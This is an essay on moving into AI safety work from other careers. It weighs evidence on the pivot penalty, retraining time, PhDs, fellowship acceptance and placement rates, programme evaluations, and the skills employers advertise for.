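The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the study, praises the data and the breadth of the method but argues that the study includes too little about the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggests other explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish, and questions the analysis's use of journals rather than fields.

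Even if the pivot penalty is real, moving could be worthwhile for a scientist if it means somewhat worse work on a much more important problem. A chemist whose papers on AI risk have half the impact of their chemistry papers could still do more good by moving, if AI risk matters more than twice as much and impact within science is a reasonable measure of progress on it. The penalty is a reason not to move, but people who want to work on AI safety usually think the reasons for moving are strong.

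A change of topic is also different from a change of tasks. The pivot penalty concerns changes of topic, such as when a statistician who has spent years designing medical trials starts designing tests of AI models, which is much the same work. The German wage losses concern changes of tasks, such as when a machine learning researcher becomes a lobbyist on AI. A doctor who retrains as a machine learning researcher changes both topic and tasks, and could expect both the pivot penalty and the wage losses.

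An outsider can sometimes solve a problem that specialists could not, because they may bring a method that is routine in their old field and unknown in the new one. They have not retrained, and would have been less useful if they had spent years learning what the specialists already knew. Most scientists who change topic have no such method to offer, so as a group they can do worse on average even though a few do very well.

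Outsiders are most likely to succeed in this way when someone else has already defined the problem. A cryptographer may be able to tell quickly whether a proposed scheme for verifying AI chips is secure, but deciding whether chip verification is worth working on requires context the cryptographer lacks. Experienced professionals who want to use a specialist skill in AI safety therefore have reason to look for a team with a clear question before choosing their own question.

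*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used administrative records to study the ages of people who started companies in the United States. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, the data covered 2.7 million founders whose companies went on to hire at least one employee. Their average age was 42. Among founders of the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 companies, it was 45, and the results were similar for high-technology industries.

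The most successful founders were older on average, which suggests that age is no great handicap, even in an activity that people associate with the young. The average of 45 alone is weaker evidence, since it could just mean that most founders are middle-aged. Azoulay and colleagues also found that founders who had worked in the same industry before were much more likely to succeed. The study was observational, though, and people with long experience in an industry often have savings and contacts too, which could explain some of their success.

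The founder study therefore supports the value of experience in the same industry more than the value of experience in general. Someone who starts a company to protect AI models after 15 years in computer security resembles the successful founders. The study gives less reason for optimism about someone who has run a restaurant chain and starts an AI safety research institute, because they have management experience but are new to the industry.

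### What is different about a young field

All these studies concern established occupations, in which a newcomer competes with people who have decades of experience. Specialists in AI safety have fewer years of experience, so people who arrive from other fields could be at less of a disadvantage, particularly in areas that are still taking shape, such as AI security and technical governance. Nobody has measured this, and the argument applies less to machine learning itself, which is much older than AI safety.

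Rapid growth also changes which skills are in demand. Per Scholas taught people to repair and refurbish computers in the early 2000s and had switched to a wider range of computing skills by the early 2010s. Trials in the two periods found second-year gains of 35% and 26%. The organisation could adapt its training because its staff kept in touch with employers. Someone who puts together their own two-year reading list in machine learning lacks that guidance and may finish with skills that employers no longer want.

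Skills that are scarce today may also become common. Katz and colleagues considered whether trainees had earned more only because they learned a scarce skill early, in which case their advantage should have faded as others learned it too. The advantage lasted at least five years, so a temporary shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But network administration and nursing are large occupations. In a field of little more than a thousand people, a few good training programmes could fill a shortage of junior researchers within a few years, while a shortage of people with fifteen years of management experience would take much longer to fill.

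The successful programmes also gave trainees certificates that employers across an industry recognised. AI safety has no standard qualification, so people who retrain have to prove their ability in other ways, such as publishing an experiment or getting a reference from a mentor.

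## How long machine learning training takes and where it leads

Published estimates of how long it takes to retrain in machine learning range from about a month to several years, mainly because people start with different skills and have different goals, such as learning to write machine learning code, getting a first job or leading research.

### Estimates of the time

Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018) recounts how Daniel Ziegler became a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team after leaving a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He prepared for the job in six weeks, whereas the PhD might have taken six years.

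Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain who had also left a PhD, described Ziegler's method in 80,000 Hours' guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Ziegler first asked Dario Amodei, who led the team, for advice. He then worked full time with a housemate on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 papers and programmed a handful of the main algorithms themselves, spending two to ten days on each. They tried each algorithm on easy tasks before harder ones such as Atari games, and debugged one until it nearly matched OpenAI's version.

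Six weeks was enough for Ziegler because he already had a computer science degree from MIT, strong programming skills and a basic knowledge of machine learning. Olsson wrote for similar people, who could pass a software engineering interview at Google. She estimated that, after learning the basics, they would need at least 200 hours to learn to implement and debug machine learning algorithms.

Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, often heard from software engineers who wanted to quit their jobs and apply for safety work. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), he advised them not to resign unless they could easily get another job. He suggested they spend a month trying to reproduce a paper from an AI safety workshop, perhaps while applying for internships. Those who got nowhere could try for an ordinary machine learning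 job, then a master's degree, and then spend three months reproducing more papers before trying again. If all of that failed, Carey thought they should consider other work. A stopping rule like this is particularly useful to experienced professionals, who give up a full salary for every extra month they study.

*Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, from about 2022, starts at a much earlier stage, with people who can't yet program. It divides the path into seven levels, from the arguments about AI risk, through programming and deep learning, to original experiments. It estimates that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours, so all seven take at least 700 to 1,400. A student who hoped to become a research engineer wrote the guide, so the total is a guess based on other guides and conversations. A commenter who hires engineers would have put the AI safety reading at a later level,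 because good engineers can learn it on the job more easily than machine learning.

The table converts these estimates to a common scale, assuming a 40-hour week for full-time study.

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Full time | At 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler's preparation | Computer science degree, basic machine learning | Job as a research engineer | 6 weeks | About 6 months |
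| Olsson's guide | Strong software engineer who knows the basics | Can implement and debug algorithms | At least 5 weeks | At least 5 months |
| Carey's advice | Software engineer | First serious application | 1 month | About 4 months |
| *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* | No programming | Original experiments | 4 to 8 months | 16 to 32 months |

Many working people cannot manage ten hours a week. One software engineer considering the move estimated that the learning would take 200 to 500 hours, and would have struggled to find even five hours a week. At that pace, it would take between nine months and two years. All these estimates were made before AI agents wrote much of the code that learners used to practise on.

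Getting hired takes time on top of the study. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into technical research from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years. A research engineer who made the move from New Zealand tells newcomers to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year in total, and to make sure they can afford it.

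An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken to hundreds of people about AI risk careers gave a much shorter estimate in 2026. The adviser thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. This is consistent with the longer estimates because it covers all AI safety jobs, most of which don't involve building models. The adviser recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading, small projects to test one's fit, conversations with people in the field, and early applications. The aim is to be able to talk about AI safety for half an hour at a conference and come across as understanding the main problems.

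The three-month estimate therefore fits people using existing expertise better than people retraining. Even then, people with little relevant experience may first need to spend a year in a job outside AI safety to build their skills. The adviser also reports that almost everyone who found work had followed these steps, but doesn't say how many people followed them without finding work.

### The case for a PhD

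None of these short paths prepares a person to decide what a research team should work on. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) argues that a PhD is usually the best way to learn this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and considers research leads one of the field's main shortages. He thinks people who try to become leads through independent research or engineering jobs usually get much worse training.

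His main reason is that beginners can't easily tell a good research idea from a bad one. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor should quickly sense how promising it is. A student whose mentor steers them away from four bad ideas could save two years. Independent researchers have to find out for themselves which ideas are good, and engineers who test other people's ideas get less practice at choosing.

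Gleave thinks a PhD isn't right for everyone but should be the default, because it has a better track record than most alternatives. That track record is hard to interpret. Most research leads have PhDs, but universities admit people who already show promise in research, and some of them would have become leads anyway.

Like Rogers-Smith, Gleave thinks a PhD makes more sense if more time is left. With ten years left, someone could finish a PhD and still work as a research lead for about five. He also accepts that new research agendas may matter less than he assumes. If existing approaches to AI safety are nearly good enough, the most valuable work may be implementing them at scale, which requires more engineers than research leads.

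People who replied to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argued that the delay is less of a drawback than it seems. If a PhD makes someone's research three times as good but halves the years they have left to do it, their total contribution is still one and a half times as large. Another commenter pointed out that a PhD on an unrelated subject takes much more time away from AI safety work than a PhD on AI safety, where students can contribute as they go.

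Gleave was writing mainly about people early in their careers, and he compared a PhD with other ways of becoming a research lead, but not with non-research work such as running an organisation's finances. Experienced professionals may also need longer than the four to six years of the degree. 80,000 Hours thinks applicants may first need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that good programmes expect, which would bring the total to five to eight years.

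There is a stronger argument for working with a mentor than for getting a degree. A biostatistician who has run clinical trials for 15 years has already learned to drop weak ideas and design tests that could prove them wrong. They lack a sense of which questions matter in AI safety, but a few months with a good mentor might teach them enough to begin useful work. A lawyer who has never done quantitative research has much more to learn and a better reason to consider a PhD.

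### Getting a fellowship

Fellowships offer some of that mentorship in a few months, but they are hard to get into. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to a member of its staff in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal, a London programme with nine weeks of mentored research, estimates its rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. Many research fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of evidence about hiring and training.

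The way MATS scored applicants for experimental research in 2026 gives some idea of how an experienced professional would fare:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS gave the full research mark for directly relevant experience, but cut it by 15% if the experience came from a neighbouring area and by 40% if it came from a distant one. An outstanding researcher from a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100, and an outstanding software engineer who knew no machine learning would lose 17.5. Years of managing people could presumably count only towards soft skills, which were worth at most 15 points.

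Other tracks were no easier to enter. About 6.4% of people who chose experimental research got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these offers may have been for a different one. Still, a policy official or infrastructure engineer can't assume that applying in their own field will improve their chances.

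Nobody outside the programmes can calculate the odds of admission for people over 40. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers education and whether applicants are students, and its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race. Neither gives ages or previous occupations. MATS lists technical leads and senior policymakers among the people it has trained, and in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* it invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience to apply. Pivotal's fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. Experienced people do get in, but the programmes don't publish how many of them applied.

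A rejection is fairly weak evidence about ability. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. The analysis concluded that the process can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. A broader analysis by MATS (2026) found that a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards.

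These results arise partly because mentors rated only the people who got in. If everyone on a basketball team is tall, height will not predict who plays best, though it may have mattered in choosing the team. The coding test could similarly help reject weak programmers. But it makes sense for a strong applicant who narrowly misses a place to apply again. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly at the early stages, though this may be because promising applicants are more likely to return.

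Applications take time too. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours applying to MATS alone, 13 of them on applications to particular mentors, and did not get an offer. The applicant's answers were still useful for other programmes, which asked similar questions.

Despite low acceptance rates, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Gertler counted just over a thousand full-time staff in the whole field in 2025. The estimate counts some people more than once because they complete several fellowships, but the field would still have to grow very fast to employ most of them. Fellows are often junior, and organisations have few senior researchers to supervise them. An experienced professional who retrains as a junior researcher would join the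 most crowded part of the field.

Many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standard. An additional applicant who does may therefore not be taking anyone else's place.

### Studying without leaving a job

Some courses are short enough to attend during ordinary annual leave, so people can test their interest before they resign. ML4Good runs eight-day residential courses and, according to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, pays all the costs. The courses have a technical track and another for people interested in governance, strategy or operations.

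TARA teaches machine learning for AI safety on Saturdays, using the curriculum of ARENA, a full-time programme in London that lasts four to five weeks. Participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions, according to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*. They estimated a 42% chance that they would have finished the curriculum alone, and 9 of the 19 who responded put it at 30% or less. These are guesses from people who had just finished a course they liked, but they fit 80,000 Hours' warning that many people find independent study hard because it lacks structure and mentorship.

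In 2018, 80,000 Hours suggested learning at work as a cheaper option. Large technology companies often have internal courses, some of them full time, and a manager might let an engineer spend a fifth of their time finding out whether machine learning could improve an existing product. This is realistic for a programmer at a software company but much less so for a hospital administrator.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

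*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* states that about 80% of the programme's alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations or companies. Chris Clay compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and also found that roughly 80% worked in AI safety, though he judged by eye who counted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that the true share across fellowships could be lower, particularly for short or remote ones.

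*MATS alumni impact analysis*, an earlier survey, reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work in 2024. But only 49% were working or interning for someone, while the other 29% were doing research independently. Independent research often depends on short grants, so an experienced professional with a mortgage may not regard it as a successful career change.

Only 72 alumni (46%) responded. The true share doing alignment work could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people with good news are more likely to fill in a survey. MATS describes a later survey, from 2025, as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

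Some placements are themselves further training. *ARENA 7.0 call for applicants* lists places at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its alumni's achievements, alongside engineering jobs. Someone could complete ARENA, then MATS, then find a job, and count as a success for both programmes despite spending a year or more without a permanent post.

Satisfaction ratings are even weaker evidence about careers. *ARENA 7.0 impact report* gives an average enjoyment rating of 9.7 out of 10 from 29 participants in early 2026, and *ARENA 8.0 impact report* gives 8.8 from the next 26. Pivotal's fellows also rate it highly, but Pivotal acknowledges in *Pivotal research fellowship applications are open* that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

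In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the published evidence from 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, LASR Labs and the Horizon Fellowship. The specialist used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the programmes' own pages.

| What programmes published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
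| The response rate for the survey behind their results | 2 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats next to their main figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact advertised that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define those roles or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs gave its figure of 90% of alumni in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) only in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. A commenter suggested that it did so because it was struggling to raise money.

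### What a placement rate leaves out

A fellowship that admits 5% of its applicants chooses people who would probably have done well without it. According to the audit, 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People so determined to do AI safety research might well have found another way in. Similarly, according to the outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, researchers whose involvement seemed to jump after the camp may not have needed it.

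The auditor suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Most programmes score their applicants, and scores near the cut-off are too imprecise to separate better candidates from worse ones. If careers differ sharply between people just above and just below the cut-off, the programme probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and start-up programmes.

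If 80% of fellows were working in AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, compared with 65% of applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme would have raised the chance of a career in the field by about 15 percentage points, far less than the 80% in its advertisements. Programmes could make this comparison without a survey because people's jobs and publications are mostly public, but they would need permission or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

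Small samples are the main obstacle. With 30 people in each group, about the size of an ARENA cohort, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly 22 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 people and put 63 others, whom mentors had ranked slightly lower, on a waiting list. If none of the 63 later got in, comparing these groups would reduce the margin to about 14 points. Smaller programmes could combine their data, as the auditor recommended.

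A senior member of MATS's staff replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and deliberately chooses the strongest candidates. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after taking part, said the organisation would not exist without MATS.

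The reply also argued against choosing fellows by lottery, which a commenter had proposed as a more rigorous test. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and weaker choices would waste their time in years that may be critical. The most important results, such as new organisations, can take 6 to 18 months to appear. The reply added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had evaluated MATS in detail but had not published its findings.

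These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but as the auditor pointed out, they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants. Alumni also can't know what they would have done otherwise. The point about speed deserves more weight, because if AI will soon transform the world, helping someone start a year earlier could be very valuable even if they would have joined the field eventually. Comparing alumni with applicants who were narrowly rejected could measure that delay.

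An organiser at ML4Good, which runs the eight-day courses, objected that a study of people near the cut-off would leave out the strongest participants. The organiser expects the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 together. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, since nobody has followed the best applicants who went elsewhere. After reading the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and full costs, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

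Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whether fellows had taken jobs that equally good people would otherwise have got. Only employers know who else they could have hired, and none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this.

### The odds for an experienced professional

Suppose someone applies to five fellowships that each accept 3% of applicants. If the decisions were independent, an average applicant would have a 14% chance of at least one offer. The real chance is lower, because the same weaknesses count against an applicant each time. If 80% of fellows go on to work in the field, the chance of entering it through a fellowship is about 11% at most. Some applicants who get no offer will be hired directly, but nobody has published how many.

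An experienced professional's chances could be much higher or lower than that average. A software engineer who has already reproduced a machine learning paper has a much better than average chance in experimental research. A marketing director who has just begun to program probably has a below-average chance, and the placement rates are almost no help in predicting how that person would do, because few people like them seem to have got in. Fellowships select strongly for research skills, so a rejection from one is also weak evidence of whether an AI safety organisation would want the same person to run its communications.

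In the 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it strengthened their CV, 24 that it gave them professional connections and 21 that it gave them a reference from a mentor. Someone later in their career, with a long professional record, needs less help with credentials but still needs people in AI safety who can vouch for them. They might find such people through a part-time project or a short course.

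MATS pays a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks and covers housing, meals and travel. Someone earning $200,000 a year would forgo about $46,000 in salary over that time, for a net loss of roughly $31,000. Many people at that salary could afford this if their employer grants leave. Those who have to resign also risk a long job search afterwards, so it makes sense to reproduce a paper in the evenings and secure a place before giving notice.

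## What AI safety employers say they lack and what they advertise

A fellowship or course helps someone change careers only if an employer then wants to hire them. The evidence on what employers want comes from what they say when asked and from the jobs they advertise.

### Who asked, and whom

In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI whom they expected to hire, how applicants could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. Its *Survey results* lists the recurring answers but not how many people gave each one. From October to December that year, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. It presents its findings as impressions rather than statistics and warns that it held fewer interviews about governance. BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers and turned the conversations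 into composite sketches of the people they wanted.

All three organisations have a stake in the answers, since 80,000 Hours advises job seekers and the other two train them. BlueDot's promotion of its own course has some outside support, because the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other programme.

Job advertisements are in one respect stronger evidence than what employers say they lack, because an employer who posts a job usually intends to hire someone. A participant in the Astra Fellowship, another AI safety programme, analysed 3,654 postings from 540 organisations that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each posting with the main skills it requires, often two or three. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers far fewer jobs, 69 at eight organisations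 on one day in June, but takes them directly from the employers' hiring systems.

Neither count shows who got the jobs. One posting may lead to several hires or none, and employers fill many senior roles through people they know, without advertising. The job board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising, so its totals partly reflect that judgement.

These sources are less independent than their number suggests. The person who analysed the postings also wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which warns that most of its evidence comes from MATS and a few other prolific publishers. When several sources agree, it may be because they rely on accounts from the same few employers.

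### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research found that technical organisations have plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. More money does not solve this quickly. If an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors well, it has room for 15 juniors whatever its budget, and it will turn down others who are just as good. One more senior researcher would make room for three more juniors.

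Organisations in this position look for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own questions and contribute straight away. This explains how employers can complain of a talent shortage and still reject nearly everyone who applies. Some larger organisations, however, had senior staff with time to supervise but could not get permission to create more posts.

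BlueDot's hiring managers similarly wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". AIS Hiring Snapshot also found a preference for seniority in the June advertisements, where 46% of the 69 roles had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people at the start of their careers. Most of the other titles didn't indicate a level. Only 11 roles stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years.

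The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey seemed to require less experience. Several thought that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired, except in technical AI research. The two findings are compatible if employers advertise for their ideal candidate and then accept someone with less experience who can clearly do the work. BlueDot's managers also accepted a few impressive projects in place of a long career.

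This only partly favors experienced professionals. Twenty years of work is one way to prove that a person can work without supervision, but employers do not seem to value the years themselves, so a 28-year-old with three years in a ministry may meet the same standard as a 50-year-old with 25.

### Re-entering as a junior at 45

A 45-year-old hospital finance director who studied machine learning for two years and then applied for junior research posts would no longer offer the independence that employers want most. This person would also need a senior researcher's time, which is employers' scarcest resource.

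The finance director's references would not help much either. According to MATS Research, employers trust a recommendation from a respected AI safety researcher who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A hospital's chief executive can vouch for the finance director's reliability but not for the director's research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to try next. MATS Research considers this perhaps the most important skill that technical candidates lack, and the hardest to teach.

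If an employer asks for four years of experience and counts only experience in machine learning, the finance director will not qualify until 51. With retirement at 67, that still leaves 16 years, so age alone doesn't rule out the plan. The odds of being hired are a bigger problem. In the model with a fixed deadline, retraining is worthwhile for someone with 22 working years left if the new work is at least 1.08 times as valuable as work using their existing expertise, assuming both routes are equally likely to lead to a job. If the supervision shortage makes them a third as likely to be hired after retraining, the threshold rises to 3.2. The one-third figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how the chances of being hired compare between the two routes.

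A 45-year-old software engineer would lose much less. Employers told MATS Research that technical candidates often cannot navigate a large codebase or coordinate work across teams, and a long career in software teaches both. A scientist who has run experiments for 20 years and needs to learn a new subject rather than a new kind of work would also lose less. The supervision shortage therefore most hurts people whose new tasks differ most from their old ones.

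Employers currently want "iterators", MATS Research's term for people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research, and many retrainees hope to become one. But most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Someone who starts a two-year course now would finish at about the time employers expect their needs to change. It is unclear how reliable these expectations are. MATS published a similar report in 2024, but when a reader asked how well it had held up, the interviewer replied that nobody had expressly checked.

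Experienced managers could relieve part of the shortage without retraining. A research manager gives senior researchers more time to judge ideas but cannot judge the ideas for them, so an organisation whose senior researchers already spend all their supervision time on research questions would gain little from hiring one.

### Which skills the advertisements ask for

The table shows the share of the 3,654 postings that listed each skill, and the type of employer or job where that skill was most common. The shares total more than 100% because many postings listed several skills.

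| Skill | Share of all postings | Most common in |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | Universities (86%) |
| Policy | 24% | Public institutions (55%) |
| Software engineering | 21% | AI companies (39%) |
| Operations | 15 to 19% | Leadership posts (36%) |
| Information security | 19% | AI companies (49%) |
| Management | 14% | Leadership posts (52%) |
| Strategy | 12% since June 2024 | Leadership posts (27%) |
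| Outreach | 7% | Non-governmental organisations (21%) |
| Law | 1.2% | No breakdown |
| Finance | 1.2% | No breakdown |

Research has by far the most vacancies. This may favour retraining less than it seems to, because the number of vacancies does not show how hard they are to fill, and "research" includes legal and policy research as well as machine learning. More than a quarter of the research postings also asked for policy skills.

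#### Software engineering and security

Nearly half of the software engineering postings also listed research skills. This is the best reason in the data for a programmer to learn some machine learning research, though more than half of the postings are open to people without it. Demand for software engineering is concentrated in a few places. A third of the postings from the UK's AI Security Institute listed it, compared with 12% of those from other public institutions.

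The leading AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs, according to MATS Research. Researchers test new ideas, while implementers build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Implementation requires senior engineering skill, and nobody can practise it outside the companies because it depends on their own systems. The companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. An experienced engineer might therefore do better to join such a company in an ordinary engineering job and move into implementation later than to take a fellowship, though it is unclear from the interviews how often engineers make that move.

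Information security is the existing skill most clearly in demand. Almost half of the AI companies' 645 postings listed it as a skill, and Anthropic's share was similar, so no single employer explains the result. However, 80,000 Hours chose which jobs to include, and a job board that considers security important will naturally favor security jobs. About two in five of the companies' security postings also required software engineering, so a security specialist who writes policies but no code has fewer options.

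*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although regulators and other public bodies need security staff too. It said it was unclear how long the demand would last, because AI systems are becoming so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

#### Government experience

The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours named policy experience as one of the hardest things to find, along with fluent Mandarin and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI safety. They thought one to three years of policy work was plenty. This could include a government job, legal work, contributing to public consultations and building relationships.

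Interviews by MATS Research help explain the shortage. Many technically strong applicants for governance jobs did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials actually make policy. People learn much of this by working in government and can't get it from books. They also learn there to work with opponents, accept partial victories and keep going when a process is slow. MATS interviewed only a small number of governance employers, but BlueDot describes a policy lead in very similar terms, as someone who has worked directly with government, knows whom to approach and can turn technical research into a clear memo.

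A civil servant who leaves to study machine learning therefore gives up a skill that employers say they can't find and competes for jobs that attract far more applicants. A little technical study alongside the existing career makes more sense. Nearly half of policy postings also asked for research skills, and unpublished data cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggest high demand for people who understand both policy and the technology.

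Government posts also have requirements unrelated to skill. Some are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance. Many are in Washington or Brussels, which may rule them out for someone with children at school elsewhere.

#### Management and operations

Of the 349 postings for leadership jobs, such as directors and heads of department, 52% listed management skills, 36% operations and 34% policy. Only 9% listed research and 3% software engineering. Employers may assume some technical knowledge without listing it, but these figures give a manager little reason to retrain as a researcher before applying.

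In its review of these roles, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker, in which employers named senior management and operations posts as the hardest to fill. It describes the ideal candidate as someone who has run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to over 100. One AI safety nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Few people who have spent their careers in research have managed that kind of growth.

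Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has the same problem. Its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* calls leadership capacity an increasingly important constraint on a team that expected to make more than $500 million in grants in 2025. The team had eased this constraint by hiring people such as chiefs of staff. A later advertisement listed three senior generalist openings, one of them in biosecurity, and rated them at least as valuable as the funder's grantmaking jobs. This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving will pay for such people, but with only three openings, few applicants will be hired.

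These jobs vary a great deal in how much knowledge of the field they require. People in the field distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as running programmes or finding and developing staff. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire from outside the field for hard operations, because an accountant does much the same work anywhere. For soft operations, they often hire insiders. For example, someone choosing speakers for a conference on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, has to know whose work matters and why.

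At a small organisation, almost everyone in operations needs to know AI safety because each person does several jobs. Larger organisations have more posts that an outsider could fill, so an experienced finance manager who is new to the field should probably start with the largest employers.

Employers want insiders most of all for fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field and connecting them with employers and funders. Even junior fieldbuilders need to know the organisations, the people and the arguments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are close to no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. One commenter found this astounding, because environmental, labour and religious movements have been building membership and training organisers for generations. The commenter is surely right that the skill exists elsewhere.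 It is less clear whether a union organiser could quickly learn enough about AI safety to use it, and few employers seem to have tested this.

#### Communications

Demand for communications skills is highest at non-governmental organisations, which asked for outreach in 92 of 440 postings. AI companies and public bodies rarely asked for it. A press officer or film-maker therefore has fewer employers to choose from than a security engineer, and may have to accept nonprofit pay.

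Employers need communication skills in more roles than these postings cover, since governance staff spend much of their time explaining technical subjects to people who don't know them. A journalist who can also follow a policy debate could apply for some governance jobs. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly advised all applicants to publish their work so that employers can see what they can do, and a professional writer has an advantage in doing so.

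#### Law, finance and the new audit rules

Only 44 postings in three years asked for legal skills and 43 for finance. The analyst concluded that the field probably does not need to attract more people from these professions. That seems reasonable for finance, although organisations willing to hire outsiders may advertise finance jobs elsewhere.

The legal figure is more misleading because over 60% of the legal postings also asked for policy skills, and the board listed 20 times as many policy jobs as legal ones. Lawyers who search only for jobs with "counsel" in the title will miss most of the jobs they could do.

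New state laws may also create work for lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to regulate the largest AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit rule in the law, SB 315, covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether these companies have followed their own published safety frameworks.

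The companies will also need people to comply with the rest of the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists duties that include reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and running an anonymous channel for staff who want to raise concerns. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A compliance officer from a bank or a drug company has done similar work for other regulators.

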